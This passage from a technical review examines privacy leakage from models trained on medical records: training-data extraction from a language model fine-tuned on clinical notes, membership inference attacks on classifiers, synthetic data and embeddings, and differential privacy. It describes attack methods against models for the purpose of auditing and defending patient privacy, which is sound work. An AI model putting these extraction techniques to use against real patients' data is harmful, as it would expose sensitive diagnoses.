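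Lehman and colleagues also made BERT generate text, but considered the results inconclusive. Among generated sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition, 23.5% gave a condition the patient really had, compared with 12.2% for a BERT that had never trained on the notes. But the figure was only 4.2% for the version trained with a name in every sentence. The researchers warned that larger models, and models built to generate text, might leak more. Nemecek and colleagues cite another 2021 study, by Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu, which found that models like BERT tended to leak less about membership than models that predict the next token.

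Ronaghi and colleagues continued the pre-training of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices. They prompted it to write notes about particular patients, varying what an attacker was assumed to know. Prompts containing facts that an acquaintance might know, such as the patient's age, occupation and number of children, revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

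The results changed sharply when the prompt included the patient's name and date of birth, along with the date, doctor and practice of their latest appointment. The model reproduced text from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of attempts, drawing on an average of 2.8 different notes. Its output distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who had not with an AUROC of 0.91. For HIV, the AUROC was 0.82. The invented patient's former employer could use this attack, because it would already have her name and date of birth and could get the other details from a sick note.

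These figures are close to a worst case, because Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on data from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. In addition, about 36% of the matching tokens came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient does not have.

A model can supply a correct name without having memorised it. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on German discharge summaries and prompted them with the 50 tokens that came before a name. Gemma 3 12B supplied the right name 51 times before fine-tuning and 40 times afterwards. The training task was to write follow-up plans, which did not contain the names, so memorising them would have helped little.

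Szep and colleagues also found that repetition poorly predicted which names would leak. In a smaller model, the number of times a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

### Membership inference on notes and event histories

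Removing names does not prevent membership inference, because an attacker can use the rest of the note. In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier trained on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to predict which of 50 common billing codes apply to each summary. The attack used only the classifier's 50 output probabilities for each summary. It had an AUROC of 0.79 and a true-positive rate 47 percentage points above its false-positive rate.

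Limiting summaries to 1,500 tokens instead of 4,000 reduced the AUROC only to 0.76. Halving the number of training summaries while keeping the 4,000-token limit reduced it to 0.75. Both changes also made the classifier slightly worse at assigning codes.

Sarkar and colleagues gave the attacker an unusual advantage by training the attack on the target classifier's own outputs for summaries whose membership they already knew. An outsider would have to train a similar classifier and hope that it behaved like the target. The attacker also needs the patient's discharge summary, which usually reveals far more than membership does.

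Llemr, the question-answering model mentioned earlier, is closer to a model of patient event sequences. An encoder turns each event in a patient's MIMIC-IV history into an embedding, and a language model uses the embeddings to answer questions about the patient. Nemecek and colleagues tried the loss attack, Min-K% and Min-K%++ on Llemr, and all three did little better than guessing. At a 1% false positive rate, the loss attack flagged 1.46% of the training examples, and neither version of Min-K% flagged more than 1.40%.

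Another attack on Llemr did not require knowing the exact wording of the training examples. ChatGPT rewrote each question and answer up to three times without changing the medical facts, and the attacker averaged Llemr's loss over the new versions. This attack did as well as the original, with an AUROC of 0.540 versus 0.539, and flagged 1.59% of members at the same false-positive rate.

This suggests that the weak signal does not depend on memorised wording. It could come from memorised facts about patients, or from a difference between the two groups of questions that is unrelated to memorisation. Nemecek and colleagues took their members and non-members from the training and evaluation sets that Llemr's developers had already made. They acknowledge that forming the groups after training has known limitations, and plan to repeat the work with random assignment.

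The test could also have missed memorisation, because none of the attacks used a reference model and each scored a single question and answer rather than combining everything Llemr had learned about a patient. The near-chance results are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning a language model on event histories is safe.

### How far the findings apply to coded sequences

Names probably explain much of the difference between these results and those for coded models. In the family-practice notes, a name, a date of birth and a visit date together identify one person's text, and the model learned to continue from them. ETHOS records contain neither names nor exact dates, so an attacker has to supply a sequence of codes unique to the patient. Stibbe and colleagues tried this with the shortest unique sequence from the start of each record and found no sign that their model leaked depression diagnoses.

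Clinical notes also repeat long passages about the same person, because doctors often copy text from one note into the next. The family-practice patients had an average of 14 notes each. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that an altered copy of a passage can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual deduplication methods leave such copies in place. Repeats in coded records are less specific to one patient, because thousands of others may have the same diabetes code, but no one else has the same copied paragraph about their divorce and drinking.

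The language models are also much larger relative to their clinical training data:

| Training data | Parameters per training token | What the model retained |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of 228,508 patients (Stibbe and colleagues' full-scale model) | 0.17 | Faint traces of the planted labels |
| Notes of 26,948 family-practice patients | 9 | Passages from most patients tested |
| Codes of 1,000 patients (the deliberately overfitted model) | About 39, if records were of average length | Nearly all the planted labels |

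The comparison is rough because Qwen3.5-9B already used much of its capacity for what it had learned before training on any notes, but the last row shows that models can memorise coded records almost completely when trained on few patients. Repetition alone does not explain the differences. The best Yale model made only seven passes over its 10,000 records, while the full-scale coded model made about 600 passes over far more patients and retained little about each. A hospital that converted its event sequences to text and fine-tuned a large language model on a few thousand patients might see much more memorisation than Stibbe and colleagues found, even with no names in the data.

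Match rates measured on models trained on clinical text do not apply to models trained on coded records. In ETHOS, fifteen laboratory results take up 30 tokens, and half of those are test names that a model could predict correctly for almost any patient. An auditor of a coded model should therefore give more weight to matches on improbable tokens.

Codes also leave out much of what notes contain, such as a remark that the patient's father has died. But a model trained on codes can output a diagnosis of HIV or alcohol dependence in just one or two tokens, which may be what an attacker wants.

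Researchers could test the effect of the format directly by training two models of the same size on the same patients, one on their notes and the other on their codes, with the same people held out of both. MIMIC-III contains notes and diagnosis codes for the same patients, so the data already exist.

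## Leakage through synthetic records and embeddings

The membership attacks described so far need the model's probabilities, which a hospital can withhold. It could keep the model private and publish only synthetic records, which are records of invented patients generated by the model. It could also let outsiders submit part of a record and return only an embedding. The former employer would then have only the synthetic records or the embeddings to work from.

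Hospitals publish synthetic records to share the statistics of real ones without describing any real person, but a generator can still copy its training data. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of synthetic financial data that contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Copying is harder to notice in medical records without names, so an attacker has to compare the synthetic records with the target's real records.

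### Looking for synthetic records near the target

The simplest attacks assume that a generator which has memorised a patient's record will produce records unusually similar to it. The attacker needs the record suspected of being in the training data and a way to measure the distance between two records.

One attack finds the synthetic record closest to the target's and treats a short distance as a sign of membership. The Monte Carlo attack instead counts how many of the $N$ synthetic records $g_1,\dots,g_N$ lie within some distance $\theta$ of the target's record $x$:

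$$A_{\text{MC}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x,g_n)\le\theta\big].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the distance $d$ is at most $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker can set $\theta$ to the median distance from each tested record to its nearest synthetic record.

Both attacks tend to misclassify ordinary patients as memorised. A generator that has learned to model routine hospital stays will produce many of them, so anyone with a routine stay will have close synthetic neighbours. It will produce few records like an unusual patient's, even if it has memorised that patient.

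### Dividing by the population density

Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*. Their attack, DOMIAS, scores a record by

$$A_{\text{DOMIAS}}(x)=f\!\left(\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}\right),$$

where $p_G(x)$ is the density of synthetic records around $x$ and $p_R(x)$ is the density of real patients there. The function $f$ can be any increasing function, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A ratio well above 1 means that the generator produces more records like this one than the population would explain.

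The invented counts below compare 20,000 synthetic records with 20,000 real patients whom the generator never trained on:

| | Routine patient, not in the training data | Unusual patient, in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records nearby | 400 | 6 |
| Real patients nearby | 400 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo score | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Density ratio | 1 | 6 |

The Monte Carlo attack ranks the wrong patient higher, while DOMIAS gets the order right. Like a reference model in LiRA, the real patients show what to expect without memorisation.

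Dividing by the population density also makes the score independent of the scale used to express the data. Suppose the density of synthetic stays is 0.2 per day around a length of 1 day and 0.003 per day around 100 days. If the attacker switches to the natural logarithm of the length, these densities become 0.2 and 0.3, so a score based on synthetic density alone now ranks the 100-day patient higher. The switch multiplies the density of real stays by the same factors, so the ratio stays the same.

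The attacker needs real records from a similar population. Van Breugel and colleagues consider this realistic because a hospital can control access to its own data but cannot stop an attacker from getting similar data elsewhere.

Van Breugel and colleagues found that DOMIAS beat earlier attacks, especially on uncommon records, which may belong to under-represented groups. Attacks that use only the synthetic density give these people low scores, so they look safe. They argue that such failures have created a false impression of privacy. In a 2020 competition on synthetic data, for example, no attacker beat guessing on at least half of the datasets.

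The density ratio is hard to estimate for the patients who matter most. With six synthetic records and one real patient nearby, adding or removing one or two records would change the ratio substantially. The ratio is even harder to estimate for patient event sequences, which can differ from one another in hundreds of ways and may have no close neighbours.

An attacker who knows how the generator works may not need to estimate densities. *TAMIS* (2025) describes MAMA-MIA, an attack that compares the statistics the generator probably measured in its training data and preserved in its output. The attack requires knowing the generator's method and all its settings.

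### Four generators trained on intensive-care data

Zhumagambetov and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on intensive-care data from MIMIC-IV. They used nine series from the first 48 hours of each stay, including heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose, with a value every ten minutes, for a total of 2,592 values per stay. The full training set had 21,057 stays from 16,320 patients, and the held-out set had 22,463 stays from other patients.

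They trained four generators, each of a different type. GHOSTS is a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates records and another is trained to tell them from real ones. KoVAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses records and learns to rebuild them. Diffusion-TS starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a record. HALO is a language model designed to generate coded diagnoses, procedures and drugs, which makes it the closest of the four to the models of patient event sequences. Here, though, it generated measurements converted into tokens.

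The researchers varied the size of the training set and attacked 20,000 synthetic stays from each generator. These are the AUROCs of the Monte Carlo attack:

| Training stays | Diffusion-TS | KoVAE | HALO | GHOSTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
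| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The other attacks, including two versions of DOMIAS, also did no better than chance once the training set exceeded about 500 stays. The results were much the same for attacks on only fixed facts such as age, sex and marital status, which GHOSTS and HALO also generate.

Several of the attacks need real patient records for comparison, and records from other hospitals worked as well as held-out records from the same hospital. Zhumagambetov and colleagues used 8,348 stays from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals, and obtained similar AUROCs against the generators with small training sets. This supports van Breugel and colleagues' assumption about what an attacker can obtain. A hospital therefore can't protect a badly overfitted generator by keeping the rest of its records private.

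### Whether these generators preserve privacy

The paper's experiments support a narrower conclusion than its full title, which describes such models as "privacy preserving", or its discussion, which argues that their synthetic data can count as anonymous under reasonable conditions.

Some of the attacks could hardly have succeeded. As a check, the researchers replaced the synthetic data with the generator's real training data, which any working attack should recognise. In a harder version, the attacker received only 80% of the training data. These are the AUROCs with all 21,057 stays:

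| Attack | All training data released | 80% released |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Monte Carlo | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Nearest distance, adjusted using reference patients | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DOMIAS, simple density estimate | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| DOMIAS, neural density estimate | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Classifier trained to separate synthetic from real records | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the 80% version, a perfect detector of copies would score 0.90, since it would identify four-fifths of the members and guess on the rest. The nearest-distance attack reaches this score. All four attacks that use reference patients score below 0.6, even though the released data contain most of the training records verbatim. Their failure against synthetic data is therefore very weak evidence of privacy. Zhumagambetov and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks failed the check and suggest that the neural version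 of DOMIAS could not estimate the density of such data.

The two attacks that passed the check would have detected a generator that copied most of its training data. They could still miss a few copied patients, because average results can hide exposed patients, as they did in the audits of medical classifiers. If a generator made exact copies of 1% of its 21,057 training stays (about 210) and leaked nothing about the rest, the AUROC would be only about 0.505.

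The researchers also compressed each stay's 2,592 numbers into 40 before running most of the distance and density attacks on the series. These 40 keep about 99% of the variation between stays, but the compression could lose a brief and very unusual event in one patient's record.

Larger training sets also left the attacker with less evidence about each patient. If every generator released 20,000 stays, there were 800 synthetic stays for each real one at the smallest size and slightly fewer than one at the largest. The fall in AUROC may therefore partly reflect this lower ratio rather than weaker memorisation. An attacker with access to the generator could produce as many records as needed and, with HALO, could also compute the probability of a given record. Zhumagambetov and colleagues excluded attacks on the model's internals because a hospital can avoid them by publishing only data. That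 is reasonable, but the audit therefore tested only synthetic datasets and cannot show that the models are safe to release.

They also left out attribute disclosure, arguing that an attacker who cannot detect membership cannot learn a member's private facts either. This would be persuasive if no possible attack could detect any patient's membership, but they showed only that a few attacks failed on average, and they describe their results as only a lower bound on the risk.

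An audit of single patients, like the one Knolle and colleagues ran on classifiers, could find what these tests miss. The auditor would use many copies of a generator, some trained with a given patient's record and some without, and compare how far that record is from the nearest synthetic one in each case. Suppose the distance is typically 5.0 without the patient and 3.5 with her. Neither distance alone would suggest a leak, but the difference shows that training on her record brought the synthetic data closer to it. The auditor wouldn't need to estimate any densities, because the method only compares distances for the same patient.

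The audit by Zhumagambetov and colleagues took about seven days on one graphics processor, although many of its training runs used small datasets. A few hundred full-size runs of one generator would take longer, but a research group may be able to do them.

Nine series of vital signs and similar measurements also lack entries that a coded history can contain, such as an HIV diagnosis or a rare procedure code, so the threshold of 500 stays may not apply to generators of patient event sequences. The researchers warn that it may shift with more complex data.

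### Distance to the closest record

Developers often check their own generators for leakage before publishing them. HALO's developers ran membership and attribute tests and estimated overfitting from nearest neighbours, while GHOSTS's developers used a nearest-distance attack. According to Zhumagambetov and colleagues, these evaluations found some protection.

A simpler, common check is to measure the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record and report that few or none are very close. This can detect exact copies but is a poor test for subtler memorisation. A synthetic record of a routine stay may closely match a real patient's by coincidence. Meaningless noise would pass easily, and a record based on a memorised but very unusual patient may also pass because it differs in a few details, even though no one else in the data resembles that patient.

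Measuring the same distances for held-out patients shows how close two unrelated patients normally are. Zhumagambetov and colleagues compared how far training and held-out stays were from their nearest synthetic stays. With fewer than 250 training stays, Diffusion-TS produced data much closer to the training stays, and it was also the generator most vulnerable to attack.

Kord and Hess (2026) used both a distance check and a membership test in *Train-Only-Constrained LM for Synthetic Clinical Trajectories*. Their generator represents each of six biomarkers with two tokens, one for its level and one for whether it is rising, flat or falling. A small language model chooses the levels, while the directions come from a table of nine probabilities per biomarker, estimated from all the training patients. Such a small table can hold very little about any one person, which limits how much of a patient's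 course over time the generator can reproduce.

For the distance check, Kord and Hess measured how far each training patient was from the nearest other training patient. They set the threshold at 2.194 so that about 5% of these distances fell below it. None of the 750 synthetic patients was closer than that to any training patient.

But none of the 750 held-out patients was either, although about 37 should have been if they came from the same population as the training patients. The threshold was apparently too strict for this comparison, so the zero for synthetic patients is not much reassurance. The synthetic patients were also further from the training patients than the held-out patients were, with a median distance of 4.28 compared with 3.17. Kord and Hess take this as a sign of privacy, but it could equally mean that the synthetic patients are less realistic.

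Kord and Hess's membership test had an AUROC of about 0.5. However, they trained the generator on simulated patients, so the results do not show how well it would protect real ones. They describe the work as a first stage and plan to test the method on hospital records.

### Reading diagnoses from embeddings

An embedding summarises the codes that someone entered, so it may reveal a diagnosis simply because the diagnosis was among them. This can happen with any patient, including one the model never trained on, and it matters if a hospital shares embeddings as a supposedly safe substitute for records. An embedding can also reveal a diagnosis that was not entered. If the former employer enters only the first codes of the invented patient's record, the embedding may contain a later diagnosis that the model memorised in training.

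Auditors look for such information by training a probe, a small classifier, on the embeddings of patients whose diagnoses are known. They leave the foundation model unchanged.

Tonekaboni and colleagues did this with EHRMamba2, using embeddings of the first 10, 20 or 50 codes. They trained some probes on a separate group of patients and others on part of the model's training data, to represent attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.57 for all three groups of sensitive diagnoses. The table compares the results for 50 codes with those from the model's own continuations, described earlier:

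| Diagnosis | Probe trained on separate patients | Probe trained on 20% of the training data | Model's continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.566 | 0.544 | 0.742 |
| Substance abuse | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.751 |
| Mental health | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.724 |

Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that sensitive information is difficult to extract from the embeddings alone, but weak probes are a more likely explanation for their result. The model's continuations predict these diagnoses fairly well from 50 codes, whether through medical knowledge or memory, so a good probe should find much of the same information in the embedding. The two tests are set up differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large.

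In some settings, including both with an AUROC of 0.500 in the table, the probe did not correctly identify any patient with the diagnosis. It may have learned to answer "no" for everyone. Only about 5% to 7% of patients had a diagnosis in each group, so that answer would be right at least 93% of the time.

The probe did detect memorisation in the toy model described earlier, with an AUROC of 0.88 when trained on 1% of the data and 0.93 when trained on 20%. But the researchers had built that model so that one number in the embedding was 1 for memorised sequences and 0 for all others. A real model would probably spread memorised information about a patient over many numbers, which also encode the rest of the record.

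A null result from one probe therefore rules out very little. It shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on a certain amount of data, failed to find the diagnosis in one kind of embedding. Another classifier might succeed. In Askari and Golnari's altered X-ray embeddings, for example, a more flexible classifier could still recognise patients' sex. Another layer of the model might contain information that this embedding lacks. Because the AUROC is an average, the probe could also have worked on a few patients without anyone noticing. Tonekaboni and colleagues accept that a signal might exist only within a subgroup.

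A successful probe would also be hard to interpret. Hospitals use embeddings because small classifiers can predict diagnoses from them, including for new patients, so a probe could succeed without any memorisation. Tonekaboni and colleagues would still treat its success as a sign of memorisation, and would worry most if the probe had been trained on separate patients. To detect memorisation, an auditor would have to train the probe on one group of patients and then compare its accuracy on two others, one from the model's training data and one held out.

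The labels that Stibbe and colleagues planted could provide a more realistic check on a probe than the toy model. At the end of a training patient's record, their overfitted model almost always assigns the higher probability to the correct label, A or B. The model computes these probabilities from its final internal state, so a probe given that state as an embedding should be able to recover the label. If it cannot, its failure to find a diagnosis is not evidence that the embedding doesn't contain one.

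## Differential privacy and its cost

An audit can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a better attack might succeed. Differential privacy limits how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about one person's data. Developers add random noise during training, and a mathematical proof establishes the limit. The noise makes the model less accurate, and it obscures rare diseases more than common ones.

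### What ε and δ limit

Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that only one of them contains the invented patient's record. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The inequality has to hold whichever of the two datasets contains her record. For example, $S$ could be all the models that give one of her diagnoses a probability above 10%. If training without her record produces such a model 1% of the time, then at ε = 1, training with it can do so at most about 2.7% of the time. δ is a small allowance for failure. In *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) recommend a δ no larger than one divided by the number of training records.

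Differential privacy does not hide facts about the population. Zhumagambetov and colleagues give the example of a study that links smoking to heart disease, from which people learn something about every smoker, whether or not that smoker took part.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that no computation on a differentially private output can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again. The guarantee therefore also covers continuations, embeddings and synthetic records produced by the model.

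### The limit on membership attacks

Let $S$ be the set of models for which a membership attack answers "member" about the invented patient. Its true-positive rate is the chance that training with her record produces a model in $S$, and its false-positive rate is the chance that training without her record does. Putting these into the definition gives

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

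The table ignores δ. Its last column shows how far a positive result could raise an attacker's belief that the patient was in the data, if that belief started at 1%.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | At 0.01% false positives | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 30% | 97% |
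| 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

At ε = 8 and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula caps the attacker's true-positive rate at 2,981%, which is no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%. Swapping the two datasets in the definition lowers the cap to 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful. The guarantee does limit an attacker who can tolerate only one false positive per 10,000 non-members.

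Opinions differ on what counts as a small ε. Zhumagambetov and colleagues quote Cynthia Dwork, a co-inventor of differential privacy, who suggested values such as 0.01, 0.1 or in some cases about 0.7 or 1.1. Mohammadi and colleagues call values of 5 to 10 strong protection, which seems inconsistent with the table.

### Clipping and adding noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes how training uses gradients. A record's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how to change each parameter to lower the loss on that record. Each training step goes as follows:

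1. **Sample.** Put each record in the batch with a fixed probability, independently of the others.
2. **Compute.** Work out a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record in the batch.
3. **Clip.** Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to exactly $C$, keeping its direction.
4. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the total, divide by the expected batch size $B$, and update the model.
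5. **Account.** Add this step's privacy cost to the running total.

With learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

If the clipping threshold $C$ is 1, a routine record's gradient of length 0.5 stays unchanged, while a very unusual record's gradient of length 20 is scaled down to length 1. Neither record can change the summed gradient by more than 1, and the noise obscures a change of that size.

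*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the simplest accounting rule, which is that $t$ steps with a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ each have a total loss of at most $t\varepsilon$. By that rule, the limit for 10,000 steps at 0.01 each is 100. Programs called privacy accountants calculate a much lower total, because the noise is very unlikely to be at its most revealing in every step and because each record enters only some batches.

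*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this helps. Google trained the VaultGemma language model for 100,000 steps with σ at only 0.61, yet the total ε was at most 2. The training data held about 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that computing separate gradients takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. In their September 2026 study, Knolle and colleagues had to cut their models from 14 million to 1.9 million parameters for the private runs, which still took about 8,200 of the project's 10,000 GPU hours.

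### Why attacks usually fall short of the limit

The privacy accounting assumes an attacker who knows every other training record and sees the model after every update. It also assumes that the target's clipped gradient is as long and as distinctive as possible. A real attacker sees the finished model at most, and often only its outputs. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* calls this a mismatch, because DP-SGD protects the weights even when the owner never releases them. Most patients' gradients also resemble those of other patients, so the noise hides them more easily than the accounting assumes.

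A strong attacker can nevertheless come close to the limit. The audit by Agrawal and colleagues described earlier, which measured every update, found an ε of at least 6.7 for a model with a proven limit of 8. A hospital that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore choose ε based on the proven limit rather than on how poorly current attacks perform.

### Records, windows and patients

A developer has to choose the unit of privacy. If the unit is one hospital visit, the guarantee covers datasets that differ by a single visit, and it is weaker for a patient who had ten. Covering all ten visits means applying the inequality ten times, so a record-level ε of 1 can weaken to 10 for that patient. The allowance for failure, δ, also grows, and can rise from one in a million to about 1.3%.

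VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues split long documents into several sequences and included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each sequence separately. This approach would protect patient records poorly. The longest record in Stibbe and colleagues' training set fills at least 109 of their model's windows, so an ε of 2 per window could add up to 218 for that patient.

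A single window can also contain records from several patients. Placidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard approach in *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling*. Developers join all records into one stream and take windows from it. If the windows start at fixed positions, removing one patient shifts the contents of every later window, so the two datasets in the definition of differential privacy differ in far more than that patient's data.

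To protect whole patients, a developer could change the procedure like this:

1. Cut each record into windows that contain nobody else's events.
2. Sample patients instead of windows.
3. For each sampled patient, compute the gradient on all their windows, or on a random few, and take the average.
4. Clip that average to length $C$.
5. Add up the results over patients, add the noise, and account with the patient as the unit.

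If the gradients for the patient with 109 windows all had length 1 and pointed the same way, clipping each window's gradient to 1 would let this patient change the total by 109, while clipping their average to 1 would limit the change to 1. A cruder method keeps at most $k$ windows per patient and clips each window's gradient to $C/k$. This gives the same guarantee but loses information, because it shortens long gradients even when they would have partly cancelled out.

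Clipping by patient reduces the influence of people who spent a lot of time in hospital, whose records supply most of the tokens. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that such reweighting also changes the clinical information a model is trained on. This need not hurt accuracy, since Placidi and colleagues found that sampling by patient, with an adjustable weighting, improved predictions on MIMIC-IV compared with the standard stream. Their aim was better prediction, but private training also requires sampling by patient.

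### Protecting records and protecting patients

Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy on medical classifiers in both of their studies. In the June study, they protected individual records in the heart-trace dataset PTB-XL and the mammogram dataset EMBED, training 200 models at each level of protection. Patients' risk fell as ε got smaller. At ε = 1, however, the attack's AUROC for some patients exceeded the limit that the guarantee implied.

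This is consistent with the mathematics. The limit applied to one record, and many patients had contributed several. Knolle and colleagues also calculated the limit from the exact noise they had used, which made it tighter than the general formula's maximum AUROC of 0.73 at ε = 1. A rough calculation puts their limit near 0.58 for PTB-XL. Each record's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so some of the 18,869 patients would exceed that limit by chance alone.

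The September study gives stronger evidence that the unit of protection matters. It compared record-level and patient-level protection at ε = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on two ECG datasets, HEEDB and MIMIC-ECG, the latter from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. For patient-level protection, the researchers kept only each patient's latest training record, which cut MIMIC-ECG from 475,512 records to 146,332 and HEEDB from 6.1 million to 1.8 million.

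With record-level protection, training on a patient's records detectably changed the predictions for a substantial share of records, even at ε = 1. At the weakest settings, some predictions for later records moved by more than 40 percentage points. With patient-level protection, Knolle and colleagues found at most two affected later records in MIMIC-ECG at any setting, and none in HEEDB. Up to 74,070 MIMIC-ECG training records were affected, but only under weak protection.

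The patient-level HEEDB models showed no detectable change in any record at an ε of 1,000. The privacy guarantee cannot fully explain this, because an ε that large permits practically any leak. Clipping, a little noise and having only one record from each of 1.8 million patients may have been enough. The researchers also warn that duplicate entries for one person, or close similarities between relatives, can weaken patient-level protection.

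Accuracy on new patients fell as protection increased. Knolle and colleagues plot this loss without giving figures, and they think it overstates how much accuracy differential privacy takes away. They discarded about 70% of the training records for the patient-level models before adding any noise, and they tuned the training settings only at ε = 100. Clipping several of a patient's records together would avoid discarding most of the data.

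### What the noise costs in accuracy

Mohammadi and colleagues collected results from studies published up to March 2025. This selection shows how widely the cost varies, with the ε in brackets:

| Data | Measure | Without privacy | Stronger protection | Weaker protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated health records | AUROC | 0.800 | 0.661 (1) | 0.678 (10) |
| Intensive-care time series | Accuracy | 88.5% | 75.3% (2) | 78.2% (10) |
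| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.840 (0.5) | 0.874 (7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.92 (0.5) | 0.993 (8) |
| Skin images | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (3) | 61.2% (10) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and datasets differ. Generated health records are the closest to patient event sequences, and for them, relaxing ε from 1 to 10 recovered little of the lost performance. Clipping or another change to training may have reduced performance more than the noise did. The review found few studies that followed patients over time and many that did not report δ or the accounting method.

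Pre-training can greatly reduce the cost. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained chest X-ray classifiers from five starting points, using 591,884 images from five datasets. These are the average AUROCs:

| Starting point | Without privacy | ε of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.521 |
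| Pre-trained on labelled photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Pre-trained on unlabelled photographs | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Pre-trained on chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Pre-trained on chest X-rays with ε = 7.9 | 0.844 | 0.772 |

A model already pre-trained on chest X-rays has less to learn from the noisy updates. The two X-ray starting points had a further advantage because their pre-training covered the same five findings as the final task. Their private runs also used a lower learning rate, so the table does not isolate the effect of pre-training on X-ray images.

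Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues reduced the loss further by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. At the strictest privacy setting, the classifiers pre-trained on ordinary chest X-rays lost 0.018 and 0.025 of AUROC on two datasets, compared with 0.038 and 0.055 when every parameter was trained.

The best results, however, come from private fine-tuning after ordinary pre-training, which protects the hospital's own patients but not those whose X-rays were used in pre-training. The method in the last row covers both groups, though its ε of 7.9 is a weak guarantee for the hospital's own patients. All of these guarantees apply to a single X-ray, so patients with several have less protection. A hospital could also privately fine-tune an event-sequence model that another institution had pre-trained, but this would not protect the patients whose records were used in pre-training.

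### Who loses most accuracy

Private training limits what a model can learn from any one patient, including a patient who is the only one in the data with a particular disease. Suppose a model trained without the record of the single patient with acute porphyria, discussed earlier, would recognise the next case 1% of the time. By the same inequality that limits attackers, a model trained with the record at ε = 1 can recognise the next case at most about 2.7% of the time. This limit rises to 55% with four such patients in the data and practically disappears with five.

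Those are upper bounds, and actual performance may be much worse. If a batch contains 100 patients with diabetes, the sum of their clipped gradients can be 100 times as long as the gradient from a single porphyria patient, while the noise stays the same. Better engineering therefore cannot fully remove the loss of accuracy on rare cases at a strict patient-level ε, in line with Feldman's argument that accuracy on such cases requires memorisation.

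There is less clinical evidence than theory on how differential privacy affects different groups. Mohammadi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that compared groups, and their results were mixed. In work on speech disorders, privacy harmed some age groups more than others, but an earlier study of chest X-rays found largely no increase in differences by age or sex, according to Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues.

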